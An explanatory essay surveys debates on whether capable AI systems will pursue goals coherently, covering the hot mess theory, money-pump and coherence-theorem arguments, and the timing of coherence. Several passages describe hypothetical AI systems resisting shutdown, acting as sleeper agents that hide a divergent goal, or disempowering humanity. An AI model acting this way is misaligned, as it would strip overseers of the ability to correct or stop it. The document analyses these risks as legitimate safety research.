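# Coherent agency, capability and danger in AI systems

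## What coherence, capability and danger mean

Coherent agency is the steady pursuit of goals by a system whose actions fit together across time and situations. It matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, because a well-known argument for catastrophe depends on it. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, described the argument in his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. In this argument, developers build a machine far more intelligent than any person or institution. Its goal differs slightly from what people want, and it pursues that goal so effectively that even the slight difference leads to disaster. In the usual illustration, the owner of a paperclip company tells such a machine to maximise production, and the machine overthrows governments and covers the Earth in factories. The argument assumes that the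 machine sticks to its goal. An equally intelligent machine that kept changing course might do a great deal of damage, but it is much less clear that it would cause this kind of disaster.

Capability and coherence can vary separately. A program that prints random words can do nothing useful, and its output serves no goal. A thermostat can do very little, but everything it does serves to keep a room near one temperature. A chess engine plays better than any human and every move serves to win the game, but it can only play chess. A person can learn chess, run a household and repair a thermostat, but is less coherent than the thermostat or the chess engine, and may make a resolution in January and drop it in February.

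Sohl-Dickstein drew a diagram with intelligence and coherence as its two axes and an example machine at each corner. The random text generator belongs in the corner where both are low, and the thermostat in the corner where coherence is high and intelligence is low. The chess engine's position depends on how intelligence is measured. If only the difficulty of tasks counts, the engine is near the corner where both are high, but if breadth counts too, it is closer to the thermostat. People are highly intelligent but much less coherent than the thermostat.

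The paperclip machine is at the extreme of both axes. Sohl-Dickstein calls its steadiness "supercoherence", meaning behaviour more coherent than that of any human or human institution. He wrote that most work on misalignment, the mismatch between an AI system's behaviour and human aims, assumes that superintelligent machines will be supercoherent, and he doubted that they would be. One reader, replying to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, rejected this description of the field outright and was planning for AI systems about as messy as humans, at least at first.

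Recurring questions in the debate are whether steady goal pursuit requires high capability, whether high capability leads to steady goal pursuit, and whether a lack of coherence makes a system less dangerous.

People often answer one of these questions and treat the others as settled. The thermostat shows that coherence needs almost no capability when the goal is easy. Keeping a business solvent for twenty years is much harder, and it is reasonable to think that pursuing a hard goal steadily takes a great deal of skill. But even if every system that coherently pursues hard goals must be capable, capable systems could still lack coherence, just as many people have the steady hands a surgeon needs but never become surgeons.

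Danger is a separate question from coherence and capability. Capable systems could stay incoherent and still be dangerous. In a discussion of *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one participant objected that humans sabotage themselves all the time and still control the Earth. The fate of gorillas likewise depends on humans, however muddled humans are. Even if incoherence does reliably limit harm, capable systems might turn out to be coherent, and then that limit would not apply to them.

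### Agents, capability and utility functions

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to their expected effect on some outcome. A chess engine is an agent because it compares moves by the positions they would lead to. A simple thermostat is not, strictly speaking, because its switch closes when the temperature falls, without any prediction of the effect. The thermostat still behaves coherently, so a system can be coherent without being an agent. Agents, including people, can also behave incoherently.

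Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do when someone applies it to them. It is distinct from what the system tends to do. Sohl-Dickstein made a similar distinction when he asked colleagues to rank animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and told them to disregard how effectively each one used its intelligence.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. With it comes a standard picture of perfectly consistent choice. The chooser works out the expected utility of each available action,

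EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the chooser takes action a, and U(o) is the number attached to that outcome. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a courier values delivery today at 10, delivery tomorrow at 6 and a lost parcel at 0. A fast route with a 70% chance of delivery today and a 30% chance of loss has an expected utility of 7. A slow route that is certain to deliver tomorrow has 6. The courier takes the fast route.

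Coherence, in its general sense, is the degree to which a system's actions, across time and situations, add up to the pursuit of a stable set of goals. The set may be large, so someone who cares about her children, her garden and medieval music can still be coherent. According to a commenter in a later LessWrong discussion, Sohl-Dickstein's ranking exercise blurred this point by asking raters to judge two things together: how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Mentioning a single function suggests something with one simple aim, which favours thermostats over companies. Yet an agent can have very convoluted values and pursue them without undermining itself. The commenter's example of real incoherence was a person who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment without ever changing the approach.

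### Four things called coherence

Writers on AI risk use "coherence" to mean at least four different measurable or partly measurable properties, and some of their disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

Preference consistency is the degree to which a system's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates inconsistency with a person who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. Starting with an apple, this person will pay a cent to swap it for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for the original apple. Each trade looked like an improvement, but the person ends up where they started with three cents less. Such a series of trades is called a money pump. No utility function can describe these preferences, because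 it would have to assign apples a higher number than pears, pears a higher number than quinces, and quinces a higher number than apples.

Preference consistency is a weak property, because any complete history of behaviour fits some utility function, namely one that rates that history above all others. AI Impacts credits this point to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, whose example is an agent that only twitches on the ground. The twitching counts as consistent, but it is not the pursuit of a goal in the everyday sense. Consistent choice alone therefore does not amount to the sustained pursuit of goals that worries people.

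The terms relative coherence and absolute coherence come from a debate about *The Hot Mess of AI*, in which Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, complained that the study defined "incoherence" technically and then exploited the word's ordinary English meaning. A comment under RobertM's critique suggested that the critics were confused too. The commenter is apparently Kaarel Hänni, whose essay *An Advent of Thought* the comment links to as related reading.

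Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together, compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts would achieve. A household that owns three drills because nobody asks whether there is already one in the garage is relatively incoherent. A student who has learned new theorems from a textbook without connecting them to anything else is also relatively incoherent, though more mildly. Hänni uses the student to show how capability can rise while coherence falls, because the student can now solve the textbook's problems but would not recognise other places where the theorems apply. A reply in the thread called this a less serious fault than self-sabotage, since the new knowledge is underused but does no damage.

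Absolute coherence is how many actions and resources a system can bring together on one task, however much it wastes. A construction crew has a lot of it because it can combine trenches, concrete, studs and crossbeams, which are mostly useless as a home until combined, even if it orders too much timber and pours one wall twice. *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (tsvibt, 2022) gives this building example and anticipated the distinction. Counting-down coherence starts from a perfectly efficient agent and subtracts every missed opportunity, while counting-up coherence starts from a rock and adds every skill and every way of combining skills. These measures differ somewhat from Hänni's, because a perfect agent is a much more demanding standard than a small rearrangement of existing parts.

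Whether the two properties eventually converge is an open question. tsvibt thinks they do, because a mind that applies more skills makes fewer errors, so enough counting-up coherence starts to look like counting-down coherence. Hänni comments that the equivalence is probably false, though not obviously so. A person who takes up acrobatics gains an ability, but the hobby need not serve any larger project that the rest of their life also serves. If the properties converge, growing capability will eventually make a system well organised; if they don't, a system could keep getting stronger and stay badly organised indefinitely.

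Hägele and colleagues measured how much a model's repeated attempts at the same task agree. The model's errors may repeat or scatter, and "incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from the scatter. This does not measure how large the total error is, so a broken model that returns the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent, as RobertM pointed out and one of the paper's authors accepted. Another author conceded in the same thread that the term had caused confusion and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. That author also said the study had left out how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single attempt go together. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a LessWrong response to the study, argues that at least three mechanisms produce the measured incoherence, each with its own causes and fixes.

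As a company grows, it can become more coherent in some of the four senses and less coherent in others. Hänni comments that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but far more capable. If that is right, its relative coherence has fallen, because ten people in a room can see when two of them are doing the same job. But its absolute coherence has risen enormously, since no ten people could run a worldwide search service. A company's size does not determine whether its preferences are consistent. If one division turns down an hour of engineering time at $100 while another pays $200 for the same hour, the company's choices do not fit one ranking. AI Impacts gives the example of a firm that cycles through three chief executives, one of whom expands into textiles before the next cuts everything outside the main business. Measured by agreement between repeated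 attempts, a large company with scripted customer service may be highly coherent even if it gives the same wrong answer a hundred times in a row.

In Sohl-Dickstein's essay, the effectiveness of such a company is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. With invented numbers, a company of ten employees that is 90% coherent does the useful work of nine people, and a company of 100,000 that is 30% coherent does the useful work of 30,000. He offered this as a reason his own reassuring conclusion might be misleading, because capability could grow faster than the coherent fraction shrinks. He believed experiments could settle whether it does.

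### Accidents and sustained pursuit

This section also separates two kinds of danger, accidents and sustained pursuit. An accident is harm that follows from a system's failure, where nothing in the system works to cause the harm or keep it going. In sustained pursuit, a system keeps acting towards an outcome that people oppose, and adjusts when they try to stop it. Sohl-Dickstein linked each to a form of misalignment. He thought narrow pursuit of the wrong goal would lead to existential risk, while behaviour that serves no consistent goal posed risks closer to industrial accidents or misinformation. The blog post that accompanied *The Hot Mess of AI* gives an example of an accident, quoted by RobertM, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

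An operator who notices the distracted AI can shut it off and put a person at the controls, and the AI does nothing to prevent this. But the off switch is an obstacle to a system pursuing an outcome of its own, and a capable one may have prepared for it. Sohl-Dickstein argued that plain incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a subtly misaligned and very coherent system might seem cooperative until its objective diverged from human interests.

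The division concerns how harm comes about and indicates little about its size. A meltdown can do far more harm than a weak system's persistent scheming. Sustained pursuit also doesn't require coherence in all four senses. It requires absolute coherence, because overcoming resistance takes many actions that build on each other, but it can tolerate a good deal of waste. Another participant in the thread under RobertM's critique described two agents, one less coherent than the other but so much more intelligent that it could permanently disempower it. The more intelligent agent could make itself more coherent first, but would not need to.

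Hänni's comment makes the same point with animals. A nematode may be more coherent than a human in the relative sense, but an emerging orca civilisation would still be much safer living beside the nematode than beside the human. The comment also compares humanity beside a more capable AI to an ant colony beside people. The ants' preferences soon stop mattering once people have some view about how to use the land, even if those people have no grand unified purpose and no hostility towards ants. This is closer to sustained pursuit than to accident, because people go ahead with building whatever the ants do.

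## The view that capable systems must be coherent

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe expect a sufficiently capable system to pursue goals steadily, even if nobody designs it to. Some argue from consistency, saying that an agent with conflicting preferences loses things it values, so a capable agent will remove the conflicts. Others argue from difficulty, saying that a system cannot finish a long project if it changes direction after every setback. Others argue from selection, saying that developers and markets discard systems that waste their abilities. The first argument is about preference consistency, and the other two are about coherence in the general sense.

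### The cost of inconsistent preferences

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, was among the first to apply the consistency argument to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, repeats Omohundro's example of a money pump in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A person prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. If the person will pay $30 for a taxi to each preferred city, then after a trip round all three they end up back where they started, $90 poorer.

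In a talk published by his organisation, Self-Aware Systems, as *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro concluded from cases like this that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, and must use Bayes' rule to update its probabilities on new evidence. Otherwise someone can exploit it, so that it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, added that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that appears unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. His claim was therefore that a system able to rewrite itself will by default remove its inconsistencies. He did not claim that a capable but inconsistent system is impossible.

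Yudkowsky shows that an agent can lose in this way even if its preferences aren't circular. In his example, Alice likes both apples and oranges and makes three trades. The last column gives the exchange rate for one orange in each trade.

| Step | Apples held | Oranges held | Apples per orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 | |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | 2 |
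| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Alice bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three. She ends with three apples fewer than if she had made no trades, and no more oranges. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy because another available strategy does better on something the agent cares about and no worse on anything else. If she had valued an orange at 2.5 apples throughout, she would have refused the first two trades and accepted the last, ending with eleven apples and no oranges. At that valuation, making no trades would have left her with fruit worth 10.5 apples, and the trades she made left her with fruit worth 7.5.

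The same reasoning applies to people who dislike putting a price on things. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If the hospital could use ten such machines, buying the liver instead saves 29 fewer people. To avoid such mistakes across a whole budget, he must spend as if a life had one consistent price, apart from complications with purchases too big for the remaining budget. He doesn't need to have a price in mind to do this, and might just keep moving money around until he can't find a way to save anyone else.

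Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about probabilities, using the example of someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. Someone who bets on those figures will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 on heads, and 70 cents for one that returns $1 on tails. The two tickets cost $1.30 and return exactly $1, so the buyer loses 30 cents however the coin lands. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. To rule it out, the bettor's probabilities must obey the usual rules, including that they sum to one.

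Yudkowsky concluded that if an agent does as well as possible at everything it cares about, people must be able to view its behaviour as assigning consistent relative values to those things. He conceded that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But humans might be unable to detect a machine's remaining errors, in which case they may as well treat it as coherent. Chess engines, for example, already make mistakes that no human opponent can find. This is a weaker claim than that the machine really has consistent preferences, but the difference would be little help to someone trying to outmanoeuvre it.

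### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the theorems behind this argument do not exist. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he reviewed the results that writers on AI had cited and found none showing that any agent which cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options whose outcome may depend on chance. An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

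- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z, for any Z and any probability p between 0 and 1. Mixing in the same chance of a third option changes nothing.
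- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem links avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Omohundro presented his result as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derived from a lack of vulnerabilities, but Thornley finds that he overlooked Completeness, the condition that an agent can rank every pair of options, which does not follow from showing that its preferences contain no cycles.

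Completeness is a substantive requirement, even though an agent offered two things has to do something. Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference. Someone choosing between two pots of $10 is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either pot would make them prefer it. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates Completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

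An agent with gaps in its preferences can be money-pumped too. Suppose it holds the egg plus a dollar. It does not prefer that to the album, so it may swap. It does not prefer the album to the egg alone, so it may swap again. Now it has the egg and has lost the dollar. Unlike the taxi passenger, this agent had no preference for making either swap. It could adopt the rule of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would then keep the album, which violates none of its preferences because it does not prefer the egg to the album. Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for Completeness, assuming that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can work out what it would do at later steps.

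The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but its arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume Completeness. So if agents can safely have gaps in their preferences, those arguments don't apply to them.

One defender of the consistency argument, in a LessWrong review of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, complains that critics keep attacking the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Yudkowsky's essay never mentions and which the reviewer doesn't consider the main coherence theorem. That is fair to Yudkowsky, but Thornley's objection applies to more than one theorem. Another reply is that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to make commitments that fill them in, because agents that don't will end up with less. Thornley answers that this assumes a short-sighted agent, which decides whether to veto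 a trade only by comparing the offer with what it now holds. An agent that remembers what it has turned down doesn't need to fill in the gaps.

Thornley seems right that nobody has proved that a capable agent must be an expected-utility maximiser, but it is less clear how much this should reassure anyone. An agent that remembers its refusals and reasons several trades ahead to avoid needless losses is not muddled, and a preferential gap between eggs and albums would not stop it from pursuing either of them for years. His argument concerns the consistency of preferences, and an agent can pursue a goal steadily without fully consistent preferences.

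### Whether a capable system must care about anything

Rohin Shah objects to an earlier step in the argument. As his example of the twitching agent illustrates, any behaviour maximises some utility function. The axioms also do not limit what an agent may value. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, explains this part of his view with the example of an airline that sells someone a ticket to Paris and then a ticket home. The airline has not pumped the customer for money, because the customer wanted to visit Paris and then come back. An agent that cares about whole histories in this way can repeatedly return to the same state without losing anything.

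Shah said he used to hear roughly this argument: people will build superintelligent agents; these agents will follow principles of rationality and so satisfy the axioms; they can therefore be modelled as maximising expected utility; and so they will seek power and kill everyone. The last step does not follow, because a twitching agent also satisfies the axioms. In the discussion under Grace's reply to him, Shah said that unless one assumes from the start that an agent cares about things, no principle of rationality implies that a superintelligent one must. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions from stored knowledge and rules, would not care about anything. He also thought it at best questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

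Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes two replies. First, logical possibility is the wrong standard, because coherence arguments might make some behaviours much more likely than others even if they rule none out. Second, a system that looks coherent from outside may not be coherent inside. She describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying their conversation. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, but they will probably settle the argument and drive off.

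Grace applies this to a shopping assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and after that a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for evening access, when ordinary membership was available for $5. If the assistant cares about gym access and money, but weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, it is losing a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change. It still has that reason even if an observer can rationalise its choices with a utility function, for example by supposing that it enjoys talking to gym salespeople.

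If an incoherent agent reformed itself, Shah's point would allow it to become anything, since a system that only twitches can be as coherent as one that seeks conquest. Grace thinks it would probably become a less conflicted version of itself. Suppose an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. After reform, it is more likely to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin. It will want much the same things as before but waste less in getting them, so it will push harder towards them. In her view, AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money or clicks, and few would reform themselves into systems that only twitch.

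Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that inner preferences had a definite meaning. In a footnote, Grace had defined a preference in terms of behaviour, as something in the system that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. Health points are not a well-defined property of a human body, he argued, even though one could prove theorems about them and real people do die if they take enough damage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, liked the analogy but drew the opposite lesson from it. He said it would be a big advance if someone proved that doctors sorting casualties do best by giving each patient a number that falls with injury and predicts death at zero. Ngo agreed about sorting casualties, but worried about doctors who then tried to design an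 artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because the number carries no information about cells or tissues.

Ngo's objection is more serious for AI models than for people. People can at least notice that they want incompatible things and describe the conflict. If nothing inside a model corresponds to a preference, the pressure toward coherence that Grace describes would have nothing to act on. Grace accepts that coherence arguments may not apply directly to such a system.

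Grace and Shah disagreed less than they had supposed. Grace distinguished weakly having goals, meaning having some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strongly having goals, meaning pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. She had taken coherence arguments to be about the move from weak goals to strong ones, while Shah had been attacking the inference from intelligence to having goals at all. He agreed that the move from weak to strong goals makes sense, and she agreed that the force she described probably vanishes in a system with no goals. Neither claimed to know how strong it is in systems that have some. It might become substantial as soon as a system has any goals, or stay weak until the system is very close to a perfect maximiser. Shah did think advanced systems would probably care about things, but he found this much less obvious than others did and thought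 it depended on how people build them.

### The argument from long tasks

A separate argument addresses the step from being capable to having goals, which Shah found weak. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made it in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). Some people had argued that language models were impressive but did not seem to want anything, and had asked when those predicting dangerous agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models also couldn't carry out large engineering projects, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

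He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which an observer could check without looking inside the system. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on in its circuits. A chess program already has a narrow want of this kind, because its ability to win whatever the opponent does is the same thing as its tendency to steer the board towards checkmate.

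On this view, a system that completes long projects must be very good at returning to its target after surprises. Long projects in the real world run into many surprises, such as a supplier going bankrupt or the ground turning out to be softer than the survey suggested. If each one sends the system after a different target, it will not reliably reach the one it started with. Suppose, for illustration, that a project meets fifty independent setbacks and the system must return to its target after every one. If it does so 90% of the time, it finishes about 0.5% of its projects. At 99%, it finishes about 60%.

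Soares adds a second claim, for which he says he offers even less argument. The target the system returns to need not be the one its developers trained it on. Early humans behaved roughly as if they wanted to have as many descendants as possible, but they actually wanted food, warmth and admiration, which happened to lead to descendants. The difference became obvious when later humans invented birth control. A system that is good at getting round obstacles and has picked up a tangled set of aims in training may treat the people trying to switch it off as another obstacle.

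Readers objected that the argument does not show which part of a system has to do the pursuing. A program could repeatedly ask a language model for the best next step, given everything that has gone wrong so far, and carry out the answers. The combined system would keep returning to its target, but the target would come from whoever wrote the request, and the model might have no aim that outlasts the request. Defenders answered that this still counts as wanting in Soares's sense, and that whether people can see and control the want is a separate question. Readers also doubted that all long tasks involve steering. An author can write a novel with foreshadowing by deciding on the ending first, noting it down, and mentioning it early on. Designing a machine may take years without bringing many of the surprises that come with building it.

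A later review under Soares's post accepts the link between wanting and the ability to do long tasks, but lists some ways a system could have that ability without becoming a threat. Besides the goal of its task, the system might want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override that goal when the two conflict. Its wants might be built so that turning on its developers never looks attractive, even in unfamiliar situations. Or people might decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals by themselves, despite the economic pressure to build them. The reviewer expects plenty of difficulty with all of these and complains that the post discusses none of them.

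Soares calls his central point almost tautological, which limits how much it can support. A system that finishes long tasks must keep returning to a target for as long as each task lasts, but it need not have the same target from one task to the next. A building contractor may overcome every obstacle to finishing one client's house, then start on another client's the next week, without having any plan for the city. For a system to cause a catastrophe by sustained pursuit, it must have an aim that the people in charge did not choose and that lasts beyond any one assignment. Soares relies on his second claim, about aims picked up in training, to argue for that.

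### What could make a system more coherent

If inconsistency harms an agent, something still has to remove it. Grace names three ways this could happen. The agent may have an incentive to reform itself. The process that produces the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may make it more coherent. Coherent agents may also outcompete incoherent ones. She worked out the first in detail and expected the other two to be similar.

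An agent will reform itself only if four conditions hold. It has to notice the inconsistency, which can be hard when the fault lies in how all its preferences fit together and not in any single choice. The taxi passenger who never adds up the receipts, for example, doesn't notice. The likely losses have to be big enough to be worth the agent's attention. It has to respond to them by wanting to become coherent, but it could instead conclude that losing the money was good, since every trade in the series was good. And it has to be able to change its own preferences. An AI Impacts summary, which Grace wrote after the exchange with Shah and Shah approved, lists these conditions and concludes that the pressure to become coherent is real but may often be too weak to matter.

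An agent that meets all the conditions can still fail to repair an inconsistency in its preferences. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes an agent that ranks apples above bananas, treats bananas and oranges as equal, and ranks oranges above pears and pears above apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, and tries to correct this by lowering oranges to the value of pears.

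The result is easiest to see if the agent pays one cent for every swap to a fruit it prefers and nothing for a swap between fruits it ranks equally. Before the repair, an agent holding an apple pays a cent for a pear and a cent for an orange, takes a banana for nothing, and pays a cent to get back to an apple. After the repair, it pays a cent for the pear, takes the orange for nothing, and pays a cent each for the banana and the apple. The cycle still costs three cents because the repair only moved the free swap. Ranking apples above pears would have fixed the problem, but the agent did not consider doing so. Grace guesses that useless repairs are rarer than useful ones. Her example undermines the assumption that an agent removing its inconsistencies one at a time must get steadily closer to having none, though it does not show that reform fails in general.

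Developers can correct a system's incoherence themselves. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an economics paper, proposes adding penalties in training when a model violates the axioms of rational choice. One penalty would apply when the model's stated probabilities leave it open to a Dutch book, and another when its choices under different budgets fit no utility function. In many cases a computer can calculate the penalty in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed does not grow exponentially with the number of choices. The paper also warns that a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and values, so training would still need other signals to make it behave well.

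Owners also have a reason to change their AI that has little to do with the axioms. Suppose an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and then the owner's AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. Grace points out that the AI may be perfectly consistent, since an agent can care about the day of the week. But the owner and the AI together have paid more than they needed to, so the owner will want to change the AI. AI Impacts notes that this mostly pressures the AI to share its owner's preferences, and makes it more coherent only to the extent that those preferences are coherent.

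People who reject Sohl-Dickstein's doubts put the most weight on competition as a route to coherence. Sohl-Dickstein had argued that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, and that it should get harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. The reader who told him to expect AI systems about as messy as humans also suggested defining general competence as intelligence multiplied by coherence. On this view, the classic arguments for AI risk survive if "general competence" replaces "intelligence". A brilliant system that keeps undoing its own work would struggle to take over the world, but it would also be hard to sell, and developers select for general competence because they train systems to get things done.

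Sohl-Dickstein himself multiplied capability by the fraction that an organisation applies coherently, so the disagreement is about how selection affects that fraction. Suppose one model has an ability of 100 and applies 30% of it coherently, for a useful output of 30. A rival has an ability of 60 and applies 80%, for an output of 48. Buyers will choose the rival, and its developer will profit from coherence. But a third model with an ability of 300 that applies only 25% has an output of 75, the highest of the three, although it is the least coherent. Selecting for useful output therefore favours coherence among systems of equal ability, but does not determine whether coherence rises or falls as ability grows.

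The arithmetic partly supports this view. Tripling the coherent fraction from 30% to 90% is worth as much as tripling ability, so a developer with a very incoherent system has a large gain available and will look for it. Once the fraction is near 100%, there is little left to gain, and further progress has to come from ability. Market pressure to improve coherence should therefore be strongest on the least coherent systems. This is a reason to expect useful systems to be reasonably coherent, though not a good reason to expect perfect coherence.

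A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought the commercial evidence made the opposing hypothesis ridiculous. The AI industry was competing to do well on METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete, which the commenter interpreted as measurements of how long it can stay coherent. This competition suggests that developers are working on persistence within a task, but the measurements provide little evidence about whether a model's preferences are consistent or its aims remain stable from one task to the next.

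Grace finds incentives both for and against building coherent systems. Users want a system that can take an objective and work out how to achieve it, but employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If strict maximisers are hard to control, the most profitable design may be what she calls a pseudo-agent, which pushes towards a goal without maximising a utility function.

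Grace also points to humans as evidence that the force toward coherence is not overwhelming. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people's preferences fit no utility function. Grace acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Evolution may have favored some incoherence, for instance if hypocrisy helps social animals, and engineers have taken only decades to build computers that do things evolution took far longer to achieve. An AI that can edit its own code, or whose developers retrain it every few months, might become coherent much faster than a species does.

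### When coherence would arrive

If coherence does come with capability, it matters a great deal how much capability it takes. Scott Alexander, a writer who follows AI risk closely, raised this question in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). He described the AI systems of that time as collections of heuristics without coherent goals, and asked whether systems that could pursue a single aim relentlessly would replace them at something more like an IQ of 150 or an IQ of 1,000. He expected humanity to die if the answer was 150 and to muddle through if it was 1,000. IQ tests don't extend to 1,000, so the numbers only distinguish a point near human genius from one far beyond it.

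Alexander's reasoning depends on the systems built before any AI that could kill everyone. He thought that such an AI would have to invent superweapons in secret and by itself, which is more than Einstein or von Neumann could have done. Before then, there should be many AIs about as clever as human geniuses. If these are still too incoherent to pursue schemes of their own, people could put millions of them to work on making the next generation safe. But if coherence arrives early, some of them might be sleeper agents, systems that behave well until they have a chance to act on a different goal. Alexander observes that humans are mostly bad at this. People will probably never carry out a plan that starts with five years of doing things they hate, and few who sympathise with a foreign power become competent double agents. A more coherent AI might not have that weakness.

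Alexander saw evidence for and against this view. Evolution could not fit a goal such as reproduction into an ant's brain, so ants have reflexes and instincts instead. Humans are cleverer and sometimes pursue such goals strategically, for example by joining dating sites, which evolution never trained them to do. He inferred that training hard for some result is more likely to produce a coherent optimiser inside a system that is already intelligent. But GPT had turned out much smarter and more effective than he would have expected of a system with so little coherence.

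He thought that coherence would probably come gradually, and cited the steady improvement of AI over the preceding years as support. He considered a sudden switch to extreme coherence somewhere below an IQ of 200 possible, but thought it at least as likely that this would not happen. His overall estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was around 33%. He reported that Soares, among others, worried about a jump in intelligence, coherence or both, in which training that looks normal happens to produce some key structure, and the result is an agent where earlier runs had produced a bundle of heuristics.

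The view is hard to test where it matters most. One of Sohl-Dickstein's readers expected coherence to appear only well above the level of an average human, and disliked this belief because no experiment available at the time could test it. Testing is less difficult if Alexander is right that the change would be gradual. People could then see successive generations of models make more consistent choices and pursue aims for longer, and would have some time to respond. A sudden jump like the one that worried Soares could come after years of reassuring measurements.

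## The view that smarter systems are less coherent

Alexander expected more capable systems to become more coherent, probably by degrees, and Soares worried that the change could be sudden. Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 "hot mess theory of intelligence" proposes the opposite trend, that "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be". He means coherence in the general sense. A hot mess pursues conflicting or changing goals and often sabotages itself. If the theory is right, AI systems should move away from the paperclip machine's corner of his diagram as they improve.

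### Why intelligence might bring incoherence

Sohl-Dickstein began with people, who seem to be the cleverest animals and who constantly undermine themselves. He saw no clear sign that more intelligent people behave more consistently. He had a similar impression of the language models of early 2023. When one did something unexpected, it was almost never pursuing another clearly defined goal. Its behaviour was badly thought out, and could change with small changes to the wording of the prompt or to the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices.

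He also argued that coherence is harder for more complex systems. A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, so everything it does can easily serve one end. A person can do thousands of things, and nearly all of them would have to fit together for the person to be as coherent as the thermostat. Hänni makes the same point about growing up in a comment under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. An infant has perhaps five possible actions and mostly uses them to get food and sleep. It is much harder to say what all of an adult's activities are for.

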